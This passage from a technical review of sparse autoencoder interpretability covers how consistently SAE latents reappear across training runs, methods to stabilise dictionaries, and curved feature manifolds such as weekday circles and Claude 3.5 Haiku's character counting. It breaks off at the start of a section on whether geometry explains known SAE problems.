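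The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and with more active latents, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAE latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features a model uses. They attributed the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can settle. If so, some dictionaries may be better solutions than others, and some of the disagreement might be a failure of training. The greater overlap after longer training also suggests this.

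### What counts as the same latent

A figure such as 30% depends on the matching rule. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between two directions. That is a loose match, but still far above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.14.

One could also match each latent to its nearest neighbour, allowing several latents to share a partner. Paulo and Belrose found that this made little difference to their results. But Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, report a case where the choice of rule changes the conclusion. They trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, and in one setting 48% of latents had a neighbour in another run with a decoder similarity above 0.7. Only 1.7%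 were shared under Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which also involves the encoder.

Other researchers report the average similarity after matching instead of a percentage. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 0.54 for TopK SAEs on the vision model DINOv2. They say an average of about 0.5 means, as a first approximation, that half the concepts survive a change of seed and the other half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every latent had turned by 60 degrees and none had survived intact.

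Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average similarity of 0.80 between paired latents for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, which is a different measure from the 42%. They also found TopK SAEs to be more consistent than ReLU ones, the opposite of Paulo and Belrose's result. Paulo and Belrose's main comparison used an MLP layer, whereas Song, Muhamed and colleagues studied the residual stream and selected the settings that gave the most agreement for each type of SAE. Their ReLU SAEs also had more latents that were rarely active, which lowers the average. In the TopK SAEs, average similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

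### Noise or a free choice of axes

A latent that doesn't come back may have been noise. It is also possible that both SAEs found the same region of activation space and placed their axes in it differently. Suppose one run uses the four axes of a four-dimensional space, (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, while another uses

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

Each direction in one set has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with each direction in the other, so no pair reaches 0.7 and no latent in one run has a match in the other. But both sets span the same four-dimensional space. If the latents were noise, we would not expect the second run to find that space again.

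In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tested for this difference by training 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time, and all were trained on the same data in the same order. For each latent in one SAE, the team counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7.

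On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were near that average. About half were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about a tenth were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The 75% figure isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's percentages because it comes from a different model and layer and excludes the encoder.

The team also tested how much stable and unstable latents contribute by switching off randomly chosen latents and feeding the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. Removing stable latents did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions, even though the team removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less than half as often. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents tended to concern spelling, such as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words".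 Descriptions of stable ones more often concerned phrases and grammar, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

Unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they consistently occupied the same part of activation space, which wouldn't happen if they were pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of spread among one SAE's unstable latents accounted for nearly as much of the spread in another SAE's unstable latents as that SAE's own main directions did. A classifier trained on one SAE to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions worked almost as well on another.

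The team then built artificial data in which the cause of instability was known, with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each input combined eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself reappeared much more consistently.

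This happens because the uniqueness guarantee covers only codes with one active latent. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most 3, which sets that limit. Each input contained eight features, and an average of 1.6 of them came from the plane.

But an unstable latent shows only that SAE training didn't settle on a direction, and the network may still have a preferred one. The 20 features in the artificial data had definite directions, even though the SAEs couldn't identify them. The team partly recovered these directions by selecting inputs with one active unstable latent, subtracting what the other latents contributed and clustering the remainders. This method required knowing the number of features, which nobody knows for GPT-2.

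The evidence from GPT-2 is also less clear-cut than the example of the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the unstable latents as spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. Two runs could share much of such a large region simply because the activations vary more in some directions than in others. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have evidence for one mechanism and don't claim it explains every unstable latent. A curved concept could also produce unstable latents, because different runs could approximate it with different sets of straight directions.

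Insufficient training can't fully explain the instability, because the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Instability also varies widely between settings. In GPT-2, it fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. Quadrupling the dictionary size cut it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

### Making dictionaries agree

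Song and colleagues argue that researchers should make consistency an explicit goal and report it alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Without consistency, they argue, researchers have to interpret every new SAE from scratch and can't easily check a circuit built from latents that change between runs. They add that stable parts make an SAE more useful even if it is only a pragmatic tool. They also had a language model rate the similarity of descriptions of matched latents from 1 to 10. The score rose from 1.7 for latents with the least similar decoder directions to 8.3 for those with the most similar, so latents with similar directions usually have similar meanings.

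Several methods make SAEs agree more with one another. Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE restricts each decoder direction to a weighted average of real activations. In practice, they group the activations into 32,000 clusters and build the dictionary from the cluster centres. A relaxed version allows small deviations from these averages. On DINOv2, it raised the average similarity between runs from 0.54 to 0.93, with little change in explained variance.

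Some of this agreement is built in, because runs that use the same cluster centres share both a constraint and a starting point. The centres stay fixed during training, and in the published pseudocode every dictionary starts as a copy of some of them. Fel and colleagues also report evidence that doesn't depend on agreement. They made collages of four objects and checked whether individual latents indicated which objects were present. Archetypal SAEs averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with 80 to 83% for ordinary ones. All of these results come from vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstructions from archetypal SAEs on text.

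Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries together, so the first latents have to reconstruct the input without help from later ones. This makes the SAE more likely to keep general latents instead of replacing them with specific ones. It doesn't guarantee agreement between seeds, and plain TopK SAEs were more consistent in Song and colleagues' comparison. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, nesting levels of sparsity within a single dictionary cut the unstable share from 10% to 3%, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876.

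Jedryszek and Crook review a distilled form of the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained in repeated cycles. After each cycle, the method keeps the latents that contribute most to the model's predictions and freezes their encoder directions for the next. A core of 197 latents out of about 65,000 persisted. Freezing the directions guarantees some of this persistence, but each latent must also be selected again in every cycle.

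Jedryszek and Crook's own method is simpler and adds a penalty on large weights. In TopK SAEs for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, it raised the share of latents common to different seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But it also left most latents inactive, with only 1,699 of 16,384 still active in one setting. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check.

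Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many independent runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary made from the least reproducible latents did worse than one trained for the same time from random weights. On standard tests of SAE quality, the pooled dictionary scored better on two measures and slightly worse on two others. The further training made some of its latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions have some value for reconstruction.

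### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

A dictionary can contain the true features even when its overall agreement with a dictionary from another run is low. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data generated from 80 known features. The latents that best matched the true features had an average similarity to them of 0.95, but the average similarity between two runs was only 0.77. Each SAE had found the true features, and the runs differed because they used their spare latents differently.

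High agreement between runs doesn't establish accuracy. Training rewards every run of Chanin and colleagues' toy SAE for merging features, so the runs could agree perfectly on a direction that doesn't match any single feature. Stability that comes from an added constraint is therefore weak evidence of accuracy by itself. If a method forces two SAEs to use the same cluster centres, or trains them together and rewards them for being similar, their agreement mostly confirms that the method works as designed.

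Pooling gives somewhat better evidence, because each latent reappeared in independent runs before anyone selected it. But those runs shared a loss, an encoder type and a training set. A stronger test would be whether a stabilised dictionary does better at something its constraint doesn't favour, such as predicting the effects of interventions on the network.

In October 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, proposed a standard that doesn't require stability at all. Their Atomic Interpretable Unit framework starts from what a dictionary is for, which they take to be explaining a model's behaviour in terms that people can understand. From this they derive five requirements:

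- No two latents stand for the same concept.
- The dictionary covers all the relevant concepts.
- Each latent stands for only one concept.
- No latent is permanently inactive.
- Only a few latents are active on any one input.

Here "atomic" has a weaker meaning than in Leask and colleagues' work. A unit is atomic if an explanation assigns credit to it directly rather than to its parts, which depends on the level of detail the researcher has chosen. An Einstein latent could qualify in one explanation even though a meta-SAE can break it down. Two dictionaries with different levels of detail could each satisfy all five requirements, so meeting them wouldn't show that either dictionary is the network's own. Zhang and Wang say the requirements are necessary, but that meeting them doesn't establish that a network uses the latents.

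Many SAEs fail to meet even this standard. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600, focusing on dominant latents, which account for the largest share of total activity. They gave a language model a description of each latent and asked it to rank three passages by how strongly the latent responded. Guessing would produce the correct order 17% of the time. The model got it right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap between the two groups is small, but it appeared in about two-thirds of the SAEs. In the typical SAE, dominant latents also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

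Some of these near-duplicates split a single direction between different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In a TopK SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "its" and "whose". One was active 316 times and the other 57, but they were active together only 7 times. Yet their decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations had almost the same effect on its predictions. Under a rule that compares only decoder directions, both could match the same latent in another run and count as stable, even if that run had no separate latents for "the" and possessives.

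## Are some of the model's variables curves or surfaces instead of directions?

Curved concepts are one possible source of unstable latents. Hue is a simple example because it forms a loop, from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. A loop needs at least two dimensions, since a single direction would put red and purple far apart even though they are neighbours on the colour wheel.

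A two-dimensional picture doesn't prove that the network has a two-dimensional variable. The network may have two separate one-dimensional features that a researcher has plotted together.

### Features that don't split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a way to tell the difference. They call a multidimensional feature f reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts a and b in either of two ways:

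- The parts are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of place names.
- The parts never occur together. Their example is dog breeds, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

If no rotation does either, the feature is irreducible. Real activations seldom fit these definitions exactly, so the team measures how close a feature comes. The separability index is

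S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how well one part predicts the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. A low value means that the feature nearly splits into independent parts. The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²] )

where the maximum is over all directions v and constants c. In two dimensions, this is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around some straight line, and ε, which the team set to 0.1, controls the band's width. A high value means that the feature is nearly a mixture of parts that never occur together.

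Suppose two features are each active on half the inputs, and never on the same one. Every point lies on one of two lines, so a band along either line contains at least half the points. If the points are spread evenly around a circle, no band of the same width contains more than about 22% of them. However the circle is rotated, its two coordinates are also dependent, because when one is at its maximum the other must be zero. A Gaussian cloud is always reducible, because some rotation makes its coordinates independent.

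To search for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped an SAE's decoder directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In three of 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the points lay in order around a circle, with weekdays in one group, months in another and years of the twentieth century in the third. On a score that combined the two indices, the weekday group ranked 9th, the month group 28th and the year group 15th. When the researchers combined the indices differently, the month group fell to 105th, so the indices help narrow the search but don't determine which features are irreducible.

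The team then tested whether larger models use such circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. At the token for the starting day, the researchers fitted a plane in which each day had its own angle on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's angle in that plane and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. When they tried points throughout the plane, including some well off the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

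They had fitted that plane using the correct labels. The plane from the SAE's weekday group, which they found at layer 8, worked nearly as well at that layer. It also worked at layer 6, where the plane fitted to layer 8 with labels had almost no effect. The SAE had no weekday labels, so this is good evidence that the plane isn't just a product of fitting to the labels.

### Distance along a curve

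*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a theory of why such shapes might reflect the concepts they encode. It defines a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as years along a line or dates around a circle. Its first hypothesis is that each value z has its own direction, a unit vector φ(z), and that φ is continuous, so a small change in the value produces a small change in direction. Together, these directions form a *feature manifold*, a curved, low-dimensional shape. Its basic form matches the concept's, so years form an open curve and dates form a loop.

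The theory also suggests why a one-dimensional concept might curve through many dimensions. Later layers read the residual stream through linear maps. If a curve has coordinates proportional to z, z² and z³, a linear map can compute any cubic polynomial of z from it, which it couldn't do from z alone.

Their second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them. It equals g(d²) for some function g that starts at 1 and falls as d grows. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance between their endpoints is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so for a small step

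‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² ≈ −2g′(0)d²

Each small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step between values. Adding up the steps gives the team's main theorem, that length along the manifold is proportional to distance between the concept's values. The straight-line distance between two points far apart on the curve need not be proportional to the distance between their values.

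Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colour names and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on years in GPT-2 small. For dates, distance along the curve correlated at 0.97 with distance on the calendar. The years were in almost perfect order, but recent ones were too far apart to fit a linear timeline. The team measured distance on the scale log(2019 − year) instead, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On that scale, the gap between 1990 and 1999 is nearly five times the gap between 1900 and 1909.

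A model trained on recent text may well distinguish recent years more finely. But the researchers chose this scale after the ordinary one had failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it. For colours and dates, they also had to keep only the first few principal components, and the discarded ones often had clear structure too. They suspect similarity in the model has more structure than a colour wheel or a calendar.

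### Curves that come from the text

Prieto and colleagues also found the circle of months without a network, by applying PCA directly to the data on which words appeared in each passage.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle mathematically. They assume that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them, so January goes with March as often as June goes with August. They call this translation symmetry, and it describes Wikipedia text well. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec approximately learn the leading eigenvectors, or main patterns, of a table with the entries

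Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. Under translation symmetry, each month's row in the table is the previous month's row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves, so a month at angle θ in the year has the coordinates

(a₁cos θ, a₁sin θ, a₂cos 2θ, a₂sin 2θ, …)

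The first two coordinates trace a circle. The later ones add ripples, which are smaller because the amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on decrease. Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives them an open, rippled curve. The predicted shapes closely match those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model, although the proofs cover only word embeddings.

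Karkada and colleagues also deleted every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months still lay in order around a circle in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. This analysis left out May. Other words carry the same information, since "ski" occurs more often near winter months and "beach" near summer ones.

The circle of months reflects a real regularity in the text, so it isn't an artefact of PCA or an SAE. But a language model could learn the circle from that regularity without ever using it for calendar arithmetic. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, yet it answered only 10 of Engels and colleagues' 144 month questions correctly, fewer than the 12 expected from guessing months at random.

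### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced a curve through a whole computation in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text has lines of limited width, Haiku can predict where each line will break, even though it receives tokens rather than characters and the input doesn't give a token's length. In the paper's main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", doesn't fit, so the right prediction is a line break.

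The model counts the characters in a line of text using token vectors that already encode each token's length. In the first layer, five attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) combine these lengths with the distance from the last line break. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved, and heads in the second layer refine it. The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance.

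Placing the counts along a curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without very long vectors or many dimensions. If 150 counts lay along a single direction, with enough space between 41 and 42 to tell them apart, the vectors for high counts would have to be extremely long. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A linear probe can still predict the count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit does not show that the count lies along a single direction.

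**Comparing the count with the line width.** At the tokens for earlier line breaks, a second curve encodes the width of the line that each token ends. An attention head applies one linear map to the current token and another to each earlier token, and the dot product of the results determines how much information the head takes from each earlier token. In the residual stream, the vectors for count and width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. In what the team calls a boundary head, the two maps raise the similarity to almost 1 and align each count with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

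This wouldn't work with one dimension for each quantity, because the dot product would multiply count by width and keep growing with the count, with no peak near the end of the line. Haiku also uses several boundary heads with different offsets. A single head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the heads' combined output distinguishes the two.

Late in the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary computed from average activations predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

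Interventions support this account. Removing the character-count subspace from an early layer made Haiku's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count could change whether Haiku predicted a break. The researchers also inserted "@@", a marker from listings of code changes, into the prompt. Some of the counting heads then attended to the marker as well as to the previous line break, which disrupted the prediction.

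Gurnee and colleagues also describe the same mechanism in terms of sparse features. They used a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that works on several layers at once. Ten of the latents track the character count. Each covers part of the range, and usually two are active at a time. Together, the ten latents reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks.

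The team keeps both descriptions because each does something the other doesn't. It first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone and made little progress, because it was looking for the wrong quantities. Examining the latents showed the team which quantities to look for. But the latents also break the calculation into many small interactions, a complication the team calls a "complexity tax", while the geometric account describes it as just a rotation of one curve onto another. The drawback of the geometric account is that someone has to know the variable before drawing its curve, which is easy for character counts but much harder for most concepts.

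Three dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into similar ranges, so the team calls this division canonical "in some sense". They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is zero, anchors the ranges. They also found latents that cover the same range but respond differently depending on the line's width, so the division isn't completely fixed.

### A curve in a plot and a curve in use

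Someone could object that a feature manifold is as much the researcher's choice as a dictionary is. Researchers usually pick a concept, write a template in which only that concept varies, and plot the few principal components that show it best. This procedure will probably show an orderly shape if the activations encode the concept at all and similar values of the concept have similar activations. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the word "manifold" is partly convention and partly hope.

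The main reply is that moving activations along the curve changes the model's behaviour, as Engels et al. and Gurnee et al. both showed. Bhalla et al. also report that the output changes smoothly when they steer between neighbouring values. These experiments are evidence that later layers depend on information in that part of the activation space. But they don't show that the network computes by moving along the curve, and in at least one case the network doesn't compute that way.

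In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The months form a circle in this model too, so it might find the answer by rotating six places from August. If it did, the circle should appear where the model combines the month with the number. The team found that the model combines them at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt. The circle was present at the starting month's token, but a circle for the answer did not appear reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

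At layer 18 the model instead holds an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, and only later converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the relevant part of the activations between prompts. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from the August question into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across many copies from month questions into addition prompts, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time and never answered with a month. The layer also distinguishes 3 from 15, although both stand for March and would be the same point on a circle of months.

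For this calculation, Llama-3.1-8B uses circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, or at larger intervals such as 20, which suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. Probes trained only on plain addition could find these circles in the calendar tasks and steer the answers, although the researchers had to amplify the signal to ten times its usual strength. A researcher who looked only for a cycle of 12 would have found a real circle at the month's token but missed the circles used for the addition.

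This limits what the earlier weekday experiments show. Changing the angle on the weekday circle alters which starting day the later layers receive, but those layers might still convert the day to a number and then add. Feucht and colleagues studied a different version of Llama and only questions that involve addition, so their result doesn't rule out rotation in Mistral 7B or in other tasks.

Prieto and colleagues call a feature *presence-coding* if it indicates whether something is there, such as the word "April", and *value-coding* if it represents a quantity that a linear map can read, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. Their circle of months comes from presence-coding and their circle of numbers from value-coding, but a circle in a language model could come from both.

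The evidence from Haiku is stronger because it includes the network's weights. Gurnee and colleagues chose to measure character counts, but training determined the maps in the boundary heads, and those maps align the two curves with the offset the task requires. The maps of a random head from the same layer produced almost no alignment. If the curves only reflected the researchers' choice of variable, we would have no reason to expect this difference.

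### Linear in a broader sense

These curves count against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, but they don't refute the idea that features combine by addition. In a July 2024 note from Anthropic, Chris Olah argued that a multidimensional feature can still be linear if it adds to other features and if a stronger presence makes its vector longer without changing the direction. Engels and colleagues accept this broader sense of the word and say that their title refers only to the number of dimensions. Modell and colleagues write the extended hypothesis as

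x = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …

where ρ₁ is the strength of the first feature and v₁ is a vector of length one that depends on the feature's value. If v₁ never changes, the feature is an ordinary direction. For a weekday, v₁ would turn within a plane as the day changes.

No single axis in that plane represents "weekday". The axis through Monday is no more basic than the one through Tuesday, so two dictionaries could reasonably use different axes.

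## What does a sparse dictionary do to a curved variable?

An SAE can only use fixed directions, so it needs several of them to represent a curve. A circle is the simplest example.

### Covering a circle

Suppose a variable's values lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and an SAE can use only one active latent per input. If the nearest decoder direction is at an angle δ from a point, the best reconstruction is the point's projection onto that direction, which leaves a squared error of sin²δ. With N evenly spaced directions, δ is never more than π/N, and averaging over the circle gives

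mean squared error = 1/2 − N sin(2π/N) / (4π)

The error is 0.182 with four latents, 0.064 with seven and 0.023 with twelve. Even spacing gives the lowest error for any number of latents, and rotating all the directions together by any angle leaves that error unchanged. Infinitely many dictionaries therefore achieve the minimum error, and the random seed can determine which one training reaches.

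If two latents can be active at once, three directions 120° apart can reconstruct every point exactly, because each point lies between two of them. This works however the three are rotated together, so the choice of directions is still ambiguous. A standard encoder, with one linear map and a threshold, can't compute the right activities for these three directions. It can for four directions in two opposite pairs, because each activity is then a coordinate of the point with negative values set to zero.

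Now suppose the values are seven evenly spaced points on the circle, like the days of the week, instead of the whole circle. Seven latents with one active at a time can rebuild these points exactly, but only if each latent lines up with a different point. The dictionary is now unique because of how the data are distributed, since the SAE is the same and the points still lie on a circle.

It also depends on the dictionary having exactly seven latents, one for each day. With six, one latent has to represent two neighbouring days, and any of the seven neighbouring pairs works equally well. With eight, the spare latent can point in any direction.

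### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues study what SAEs do when the activations contain many manifolds. Like Modell and colleagues, they model an activation vector as a sum of parts from different manifolds, such as a position on the circle of weekdays and a position on a scale of temperatures. They treat this as a working assumption and don't claim that networks satisfy it. Under this model, an SAE can represent a manifold in three ways:

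- In capture, a small, fixed group of latents rebuilds the whole manifold. The group can have no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions, which is two for a circle.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the manifold and is mostly inactive elsewhere.
- In dilution, several latents with overlapping stretches are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold.

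Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which many latents cover a manifold and each responds to one part of it. The seven weekday latents are an example of shattering. Under the strict definition of capture, even the four latents in opposite pairs are too many. An ordinary latent can't be negative, so two of them can't rebuild even half of a circle unless a constant offset keeps them active all the way round.

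Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE captures a manifold if three conditions hold. The SAE must reconstruct the manifold accurately, some group of k latents must span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, and every pair of directions in the dictionary must overlap by less than 1/(2k − 1). The last condition is a rearrangement of the coherence limit for unique sparse codes. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so a single pair of similar latents anywhere in the dictionary can violate it. The proof also assumes an ideal encoder.

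To see what trained SAEs do, the team built artificial data from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, doughnut shapes and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds in a 128-dimensional space, plus a tiny amount of noise. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, with between 3 and 25 active at a time.

With few active latents, the dictionary split the manifolds into fragments spread over unrelated groups of latents, which the team calls shattering. An intermediate number of active latents produced capture, and a larger number produced dilution. The manifolds were the same each time, so the number of active latents the researchers chose determined whether the dictionary held coordinates for a whole manifold or detectors for pieces of it.

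### Years and temperatures in Llama

The team then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, Matryoshka, and BatchTopK, which shares its budget of active latents across a batch of inputs. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

Bhalla and colleagues measured how well SAE latents rebuilt the manifolds of several concepts, such as temperature, age and weekday. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one whose direction explained the most remaining variance. On average, the reconstruction kept improving well past the manifold's number of dimensions. They conclude that these SAEs dilute manifolds rather than capture them.

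They also plotted each latent's activity against the year in a date. Neuroscientists call such plots tuning curves and use them to show how strongly a brain cell responds to each value of a stimulus. Most of the SAEs had latents for the year's last digit, which became active once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

This division of the years may not be arbitrary. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model adds numbers using circles that repeat every 10 steps, so a latent for the last digit may follow a cycle that the network uses. With weekdays, however, the division depended on the type of SAE. TopK latents split the space by angle and L1 latents split it with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' analysis would predict.

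The team's steering experiments don't test any of these latents. In one, the researchers gave Llama a sentence about the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit that ended with "which is". As they shifted the layer-19 activations step by step from the average position for one temperature range to the next, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. They had found these positions by applying PCA to labelled prompts, without using an SAE.

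### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE spreads one concept over many latents, a researcher has to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. This can fail because latents that together span a subspace may have perpendicular decoder directions, and latents for distant parts of a curve may point in very different directions.

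Bhalla and colleagues instead group latents by when they are active. They use the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Each latent i gets a value sᵢ of +1 when it is active and −1 when it isn't, and the model gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ )

The number hᵢ reflects how often latent i is active in general. The number Jᵢⱼ measures the link between latents i and j after accounting for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. Links within a group are positive under capture and negative under shattering, but they are strong in both cases, so a standard algorithm for finding communities in a network can pick out the group.

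On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds. On Llama, the team compared five measures of similarity using nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising links separated the three concepts clearly, as did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is, but cosine similarity did not. The test was small, and it was fairly easy because the researchers had used labelled data to select the best latents for each concept.

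The team also applied the method to a whole SAE without labels. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

Even so, Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable". Many latents also respond to things other than the manifold, which blurs the pattern of links. According to their analysis, capture and shattering produce well-defined groups but dilution doesn't, so the method is least dependable for dilution, the case that matters most because it is what they found in Llama. A proposed group needs a separate check, such as whether its activity varies in only a few dimensions, and failing to find a group is little evidence that the manifold is absent.

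### Manifolds that use up latents

Tiling could also leave fewer latents for everything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing N latents among the network's features. If feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ, and the loss on it is Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ latents, the best division minimises

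p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

One latent is enough for an ordinary feature with a single direction, but adding latents can keep lowering the loss on a manifold. When the researchers trained ReLU SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling gradually until there were dozens of latents. Part of this gain comes from a lower L1 penalty. Four latents in opposite pairs reconstruct the circle exactly with an average total activation of 4/π, or about 1.27, while many narrow latents can bring the total close to 1.

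Whether tiling crowds out rarer features depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features learned grows in proportion to the dictionary size, N. If β is smaller, it grows only in proportion to N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger would learn about five times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common manifold used so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them learned only 3 million features.

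These circles and spheres had a fixed radius. When Michaud and colleagues let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, which is four for a circle. This may be because the encoder's threshold prevents a latent from marking out a narrow stretch of the circle at every radius. If a latent is active when a point's dot product with the latent's direction is above 0.9, it covers about 26° on either side of that direction at radius 1 and about 63° at radius 2, but is never active at radius 0.5.

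Michaud and colleagues consider a varying radius more realistic and leave open whether real SAEs lose features in this way. In the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined, few latents had a nearly identical neighbour, which is evidence against very fine tiling. The Llama results show that SAEs can use more latents for a concept than it has dimensions, but they don't show whether that number keeps growing as the dictionary grows.

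### Does geometry explain the earlier problems?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain three known problems with SAEs: latents change between training runs, steering with a single latent is often ineffective, and automatic labels can be hard to interpret.

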